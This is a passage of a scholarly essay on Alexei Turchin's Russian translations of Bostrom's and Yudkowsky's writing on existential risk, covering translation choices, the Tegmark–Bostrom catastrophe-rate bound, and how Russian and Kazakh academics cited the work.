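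If τ is one billion years, a region is about 60 times as likely to survive until 5 billion years after the Big Bang as until 9.1 billion years, when Earth formed. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this survival factor with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They didn't need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because it cancels out. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, a planet with observers would have less than one chance in a thousand of having formed as late as Earth. They therefore concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years, and with 95% confidence that they happen at most once per 2.5 billion years.

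For colliders, they also used a Brookhaven safety report's estimate that equivalent collisions happen in nature at least a thousand times as often. This brings the yearly risk from an accelerator below one in a trillion.

Eight days after *Nature* published a short version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that frequent catastrophes would not necessarily make most civilisations arise earlier than ours. He seems to have been right about disasters that destroy only planets, since a planet that formed late has had no more time to suffer one than a planet that formed early. Kent withdrew his paper two days later. In their extended version, dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes. They use Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay,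 which destroys whole regions of space, and rely on surviving planets and stars for the other cases. Turchin probably translated this version, since the Lifeboat Foundation's list gives its title and not the one used in *Nature*.

The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered germs or any other danger that depends on human technology. It also excludes natural disasters that would not permanently sterilise a planet, such as a disease that killed every person but spared the bacteria. It therefore does not apply to most of the dangers that Bostrom ranked highest in 2002.

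### Turchin's Russian

The Russian title of "Existential Risks" slightly changes the paper's subject. Bostrom's subtitle includes extinction scenarios "and Related Hazards", but the Russian title leaves out the related hazards. Yet people or their descendants survive in three of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk.

The footnotes show in more detail how Turchin worked. He mostly follows Bostrom clause by clause, but some of his choices change the meaning.

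| Note | English | Russian | Literal meaning of the Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | improbable | невозможен | impossible |
| 19 | crunch | сужение | narrowing |
| 20 | advocating | агитация | agitation, campaigning |
| 22 | existential risks | риски существованию | risks to existence |
| 25 | existential | глобальная | global |
| 25 | shriek | скрип | creak |

Note 20 concerns the "memetic consequences" of taking a public position on nanotechnology. Turchin keeps the English word beside the Russian one and explains that it refers to the self-replication of ideas, or memes, "in the information field". This is helpful because Bostrom doesn't explain the word. But in the same sentence, Turchin mistranslates the best way to *prepare for* nanotechnology as the best path *to* nanotechnology.

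Turchin makes Bostrom sound more like an activist by translating "advocating" as *agitatsiya*, an ordinary Russian word for campaigning that also recalls Soviet political agitation. He uses the related verb in the next note and again in note 23, where Bostrom's impersonal "advocated here" becomes "we are agitating for here".

In note 21, Bostrom concedes that dictators could misuse surveillance and remarks that "Unmixed blessings are hard to come by." Turchin writes *Чистая благодать редко заходит в гости*, roughly "pure grace seldom drops in for a visit", and adds the English sentence in brackets, so readers who know English can check it. The Russian keeps Bostrom's meaning but is more colourful and slightly religious, since *благодать* is the church's word for divine grace. Turchin also turns Bostrom's "evil persons" into "negative characters", the Russian term for the villains of a book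 or film.

In note 13, Bostrom warns that a step in evolution may have taken a very long time without being improbable. Turchin's translation warns against thinking the step impossible, but hardly anyone would think that of a step that has already happened. The change matters more in a paper about probabilities. Turchin also leaves out the next sentence, where Bostrom introduces oxygen breathing as his example.

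The names of the classes lose some of their force in Russian. Turchin translates "shriek" as *skrip*, the creak of a door or floorboard, which is a much weaker sound. He translates "crunch" as "narrowing", which keeps the idea of compression but loses the noise. Because Bostrom defines a shriek by its narrowness, a Russian reader could easily confuse the two classes.

The most serious change is in note 25. Bostrom supposes that a good future would have to include many of the people alive today, in which case the 150,000 deaths a day are part of an ongoing and "potentially existential" disaster. Turchin calls it "potentially global". But the disaster is already global, since people die everywhere, and the only open question is whether the loss is permanent. Turchin therefore turns an existential risk into a global catastrophic one, and loses the distinction between endurable and terminal risks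 that Bostrom's classification depends on.

Turchin did not always do this. Three notes earlier, he had translated "existential risks" as "risks to existence". That phrase is accurate but ungrammatical. Its case ending would be correct after *угроза* ("threat"), the word in the Russian title, so he may have changed "threats" to "risks" without correcting the ending. He was apparently still looking for a Russian term. He may have avoided the literal *экзистенциальный* because Russian readers would associate it with existentialist philosophy. The literal form has since become established enough for academic use. Tatyana Sergeeva (2020), a master's student at Moscow State University, put *экзистенциальные риски* in the title of a conference abstract on Bostrom and AI.

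## How did the translations feed a Russian literature on global risk?

Around the time he was translating Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Turchin was writing his own book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*. Its subtitle, "Risks of human extinction in the XXI century", emphasizes extinction, as does his Russian title for Bostrom's "Existential Risks".

### Turchin's own books

The Future of Humanity Institute lists an edition of Turchin's book *Structure* from the self-publishing company Lulu, dated 2008. LKI, a Moscow academic publisher, also printed a 431-page version, which one Russian philosopher dates to 2011.

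The book was the second volume of a series, "Dialogues about the Future". Its editors were I. V. Sledzevsky, a historian, and Valeria Pride of the Russian Transhumanist Movement. Pride and Andrey Korotayev, another academic, edited another book in the series for LKI, *New Technologies and the Continuation of Human Evolution?* (2008), whose subtitle mentions the "transhumanist project of the future". The series therefore gave transhumanists a way into academic publishing, which probably made *Structure* easier for Russian scholars to cite than a text on a website.

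Bostrom contributed a foreword, which the Future of Humanity Institute lists as Bostrom (2008), *Parenthetical word*. The entry spells Pride's name "Prajd", as a mechanical transliteration of the Russian *Прайд* would, so whoever compiled it was evidently working from a Russian record without knowing the people involved. The same person, or the same software, could easily have picked the wrong sense of *vvodnoe slovo*, which can mean either "foreword" or "parenthetical word". The entry also has "pp. 22", which is more likely to be a page number than the length of the foreword.

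Neither catalogue entry mentions any of the translations as part of the book, so it is unclear whether Turchin reprinted them there. At least one, the AI chapter, circulated as a separate text, since a Moscow student later cited it that way.

Turchin recalls that in 2008, while writing *Structure*, he took the book to a geologist for review. They discussed a proposal to send instruments to the Earth's core inside a drop of molten iron weighing at least 60,000 tons, which would melt its way down. Ćirković had argued that the core's high pressure could force material back up the channel and cause something like a giant volcanic eruption, killing all life. The geologist replied that his own institute had designed a cheaper probe, heated by a nuclear reactor, but had no money to build it. Turchin advised against ever building one, because its owner could use it to blackmail the world.

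He was most surprised by how easily he had learned of it. If a friend with no connection to the field knew of a new way to destroy humanity, scientists in other disciplines might know of many more. The danger of this probe is speculative, and the story rests on one person's recollection. But it illustrates a difficulty for anyone who compiles lists of risks, as Turchin likes to do, because specialists may know of a hazard without thinking of it as one.

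In *Structure* he also tried to work out how different dangers could combine, an idea he considers crucial. One of his examples is a shortage of every natural resource during accelerating technological change. Bostrom had mostly classified risks one at a time, and Yudkowsky's calculation with seven dangers assumed they were independent. If one disaster can set off another, a series of individually survivable disasters could be fatal.

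Turchin's next book on the subject, *Futurology. XXI Century* (Batin and Turchin, 2012), had a more hopeful side. He wrote it with Mikhail Batin, who heads the life extension foundation where Turchin works. They argue that technology is leading people towards either physical immortality or a global catastrophe, and that the choice between them might come this century. To persuade readers to act, they included practical steps for extending life and preventing catastrophe.

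Taken literally, this is a false dilemma, since the century could easily end with neither outcome. But it combines the two main concerns of the Russian transhumanists, and it has some support in Bostrom's footnote on today's deaths as a possible existential disaster. Bostrom treats this as a special case, though it is the normal case for someone who hopes never to die.

However, the aims of immortality and safety can conflict, and anyone who wants both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, delaying a powerful technology by decades would be worthwhile if the delay made extinction even slightly less likely. People who need that technology to survive old age can't wait that long.

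### Where Russians could read the translations

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists *Structure* and two of Turchin's shorter texts as suggested reading, in the same sentence as his translations. Someone who came to read Bostrom could therefore go straight on to Turchin. But few Russians were likely to look for something to read on an American nonprofit's website unless they already knew about the subject.

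The site devoted to Sergei Kurdyumov, a founder of Russian synergetics, had a different audience. Synergetics studies how order and sudden change arise in complex systems without anyone directing them. The Russian translation of Bostrom's "Existential Risks" is in the site's section "Philosophy and synergetics". A banner on the site lists questions such as where the world is going, what the future of science is and how to manage risk. "Existential Risks" suits these questions well, although Bostrom doesn't use the methods of synergetics. Readers there would have encountered him as a philosopher of science and risk rather than as a leading transhumanist.

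### Who cites them

Citations are the easiest way to look for influence, though they give an incomplete picture. Four Russian-language academic texts are useful here. Alexander Vnutskikh (2017), a philosopher at Perm State University, examined the foundations of the field in *Global Catastrophic Risks in the Light of Unified Objectively Determined Universal Process Concept*. Tatyana Sergeeva's 2020 student abstract is about Bostrom and AI. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) discussed AI more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem*. Sagikyzy, Savchuk and Ryakova (2021), three scholars in Kazakhstan, published *The Future of Human and Humanity in the Philosophy of Nick Bostrom*.

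| Text | Turchin's translations in the references | Turchin's books in the references | Works by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vnutskikh | None | *Structure*, 2011 edition | Both, in English |
| Sergeeva | AI chapter, with Turchin's name | None | Both, in Russian |
| Akhromeeva and colleagues | None | None | None |
| Sagikyzy and colleagues | None | None | Bostrom only, in English |

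Only Sergeeva cites a translation by Turchin. Her reference is also evidence that he translated the AI chapter. The only other evidence is the Lifeboat Foundation's list. Her reference ends with the same words as the credit line on the Kurdyumov site, so she probably copied them from the heading or foot of a web page. Her Russian title for the chapter includes "positive and negative", so it seems that Turchin translated the full title and that the Lifeboat list gives a shortened version. This also makes it more likely that he worked from the August 2006 draft or a later one.

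The chapter had little visible influence on her abstract. She begins by asking what people should do if machine intelligence, which might remove many existential threats, turns out to be one itself. This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for his title, but Bostrom makes the same point. The rest of the abstract summarises Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which she read in the 2016 Russian edition, translated by S. Filin. That long book contained much of the case for concern about AI, so a student could now use it instead of the chapter from 2006.

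Sagikyzy and colleagues list only the English originals and never mention Turchin, but their wording shows that they used his translation or something derived from it. They call Bostrom's crunches *suzheniya* ("narrowings") and his shrieks *skripy* ("creaks"), the same unusual choices that Turchin made. Another translator might have chosen "narrowing", but is unlikely to have also chosen "creak". They also write *риск существованию*, the ungrammatical phrase for "existential risk" that appears in one of Turchin's footnotes. They likewise give the Russian title of *Superintelligence* in the text but list the Oxford edition in the references.

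Scholars who read a work in translation often cite the original, because it looks more authoritative. Citation counts will therefore miss some readers of Turchin's translations, perhaps most of them.

The Kazakh article also quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk in Russian, but the quotation omits a key word. It says an existential risk would destroy intelligent life or irreversibly and significantly reduce that life, whereas Bostrom wrote that the risk would curtail life's *potential*. Without that word, a disaster that killed half of humanity might seem to qualify, while a permanent halt to progress would not. Sagikyzy and colleagues do correctly explain crunches as a loss of the chance to become posthuman, and distinguish them from shrieks. They criticise Bostrom for reducing human nature to biology and technology, and for treating humanity as a collection of individuals without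 analysing the conflicts between social groups.

Vnutskikh knew Turchin as an author and calls him a well-known *propagandist* of ideas about global catastrophic risk. In Russian, the word can simply mean someone who promotes an idea. Vnutskikh doesn't seem to have depended on the translations, since he also cites chapters by Hanson and the astrophysicist Fred Adams in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that aren't on the list of Turchin's translations. But when he introduces existential risks, he adds "threats to existence" in quotation marks, the phrase Turchin used in his Russian title for Bostrom's paper.

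His argument starts from Lenin's idea of a single world process that follows laws and includes sudden breaks. He thinks researchers on global catastrophic risk still accept the breaks but no longer the laws. On his reading, they believe that nothing about the future can be inferred from the past and that all possibilities have equal standing. As evidence, he quotes Bostrom's remark that a collapse of the vacuum, set off in a distant galaxy, could destroy humanity at any moment.

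This is a misreading, because something can be possible at any moment and still be extremely unlikely. Tegmark and Bostrom even used the Earth's past to show how rare such a collapse must be. Vnutskikh has a better objection when he asks whether the field is scientific. If a catastrophe breaks with everything before it, nobody can predict it from known laws, and a theory that predicts nothing cannot be tested. This is a fair complaint about some of the more exotic scenarios, but it doesn't apply to asteroid impacts or to the slow brightening of the Sun, which he himself cites as likely to end complex life on Earth in 0.9 to 1.5 billion years.

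He is more sympathetic to the field's ideas about knowledge. He quotes Yudkowsky's summary of cognitive biases at length, along with a passage on observation selection from "Anthropic Shadow", and grants that the field contains a good deal of sense. He also traces the field's history through work independent of Turchin, including Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) and American and Soviet scientists' research on the climatic effects of nuclear war (1983). Russian scholars were thus already thinking about worldwide disasters, and the translations could give them a way to treat all of these as one problem.

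An article on AI and global catastrophe by Akhromeeva and colleagues has 30 references, none of them to Turchin, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. One of the colleagues, Georgy Malinetsky, uses the ideas of synergetics in the article and heads a department at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, where Kurdyumov had been director. If the copy of "Existential Risks" on the Kurdyumov site had made much of an impression on that school, this article would be a good place to find it. Its ideas about the future come instead from popular books by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Tegmark, and from fiction by Stanisław Lem and Dan Brown.

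They also have a different main worry, that nuclear powers will hand decisions to computers that react too fast for anyone to intervene, and they quote Lem's joke that incredibly fast systems make mistakes incredibly fast. They endorse a view they attribute to Harari and Tegmark, that primitive AI in a conflict between nuclear powers is more dangerous than a machine more intelligent than people. The essay suggests that putting a translation on a website for the right audience was not enough to make that audience use it. But one essay in a cultural journal can't show that a whole school ignored Bostrom, and a 2023 conference paper lists both *Structure* and a book on risk that Malinetsky co-wrote.

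### Other translators

Igor Kirilyuk also brought this kind of writing into Russian, and his translations of David Pearce introduced a different side of transhumanism. Around 2013 he organised the first Moscow meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Effective altruists have since become some of the main supporters of work on existential risk, so Kirilyuk was also helping to build an audience for Turchin's subject.

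Later translations were often more collaborative. Volunteers translated Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, and *Russian native speakers wanted as editors* then asked for proofreaders who had not worked on the translation. Applicants had to translate a synopsis as a test. Such a proofreader would probably have caught some of Turchin's slips in his translation of "Existential Risks". But Turchin could make a Russian version available without first recruiting a team, at a time when few Russians were interested.

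The audience did grow. LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded for discussing rationality and AI, now has a separate Russian website, and Deku-shrub and Matyukhin mention a couple of regular Russian meetup groups in *Lesswrong In Russian*. Bostrom put Pavel Mokin's translation of a paper by Muehlhauser and Bostrom on his own website. A commercial publisher also released Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in Russian.

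Serbian readers got a translation of the whole of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Turchin did not provide in Russian. *Rizici globalnih katastrofa* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2011) is a licensed edition from the publisher Heliks, which printed 1,000 copies. It had two translators and a language editor, and Ćirković, who is Serbian and had edited the original with Bostrom, reviewed the text. This process must have been more reliable than one volunteer working from drafts, and it gave readers the chapters on volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war as well as Yudkowsky's two. But the Serbian edition came out three years after the English one, and probably well after Turchin's versions of Yudkowsky's chapters.

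### From Russian into English

In 2019 Turchin also began to work in the other direction, starting an English newsletter about Russian news connected with existential risk. He explained that about 90% of his Russian friends could read English, and that they probably knew most of the news already from Russian media. The newsletter was therefore mainly useful to foreigners. His estimate suggests that by 2019, at least, most of his circle could have read Bostrom in the original, so the earlier Russian translations would have been more useful to people outside it, such as students and philosophers who came across the subject by chance.

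He also tried to translate *Structure* into English. By his own account the attempts "didn't work well", and he decided instead to turn its contents into articles one by one. His warning about alien radio signals similarly went from the article on the Lifeboat site to a paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2018. In another article, he divides proposals for dealing with global risks into a Plan A, to prevent a catastrophe, and a Plan B, to survive it if prevention fails.

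Some of what Turchin has added to English-language discussions comes from life in Russia. He thinks survivors of a collapse might live by scavenging, rather than going back to farming and then rebuilding industry as researchers often imagine. In his view, scavenging would shrink the economy year after year, teach few useful skills and help warlords to fight over what was left. He points to the former Soviet countries, where he says it was sometimes more profitable to sell a factory for scrap metal than to run it. The analogy is imperfect because those countries could still trade with an intact outside world, but it makes one of Bostrom's crunches, a collapse with no recovery, easier to imagine.

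Turchin has also drawn a large chart that arranges about a hundred possible causes of extinction by mechanism and by when they could happen. A reader objected that it mixed extinction with the collapse of civilisation, included things that were merely bad, such as fascism, and left out voluntary extinction. Turchin replied that he meant to show only extinction risks, but that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more likely. He offered to move them to a separate line of "second-level risks".

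The same confusion affects his estimate that the total risk is about 50%. He admits that the individual numbers on the chart are more or less arbitrary, and supports the total partly by citing the astronomer Martin Rees. But Rees gave even odds that civilisation would survive the next hundred years, and people could outlive their civilisation.
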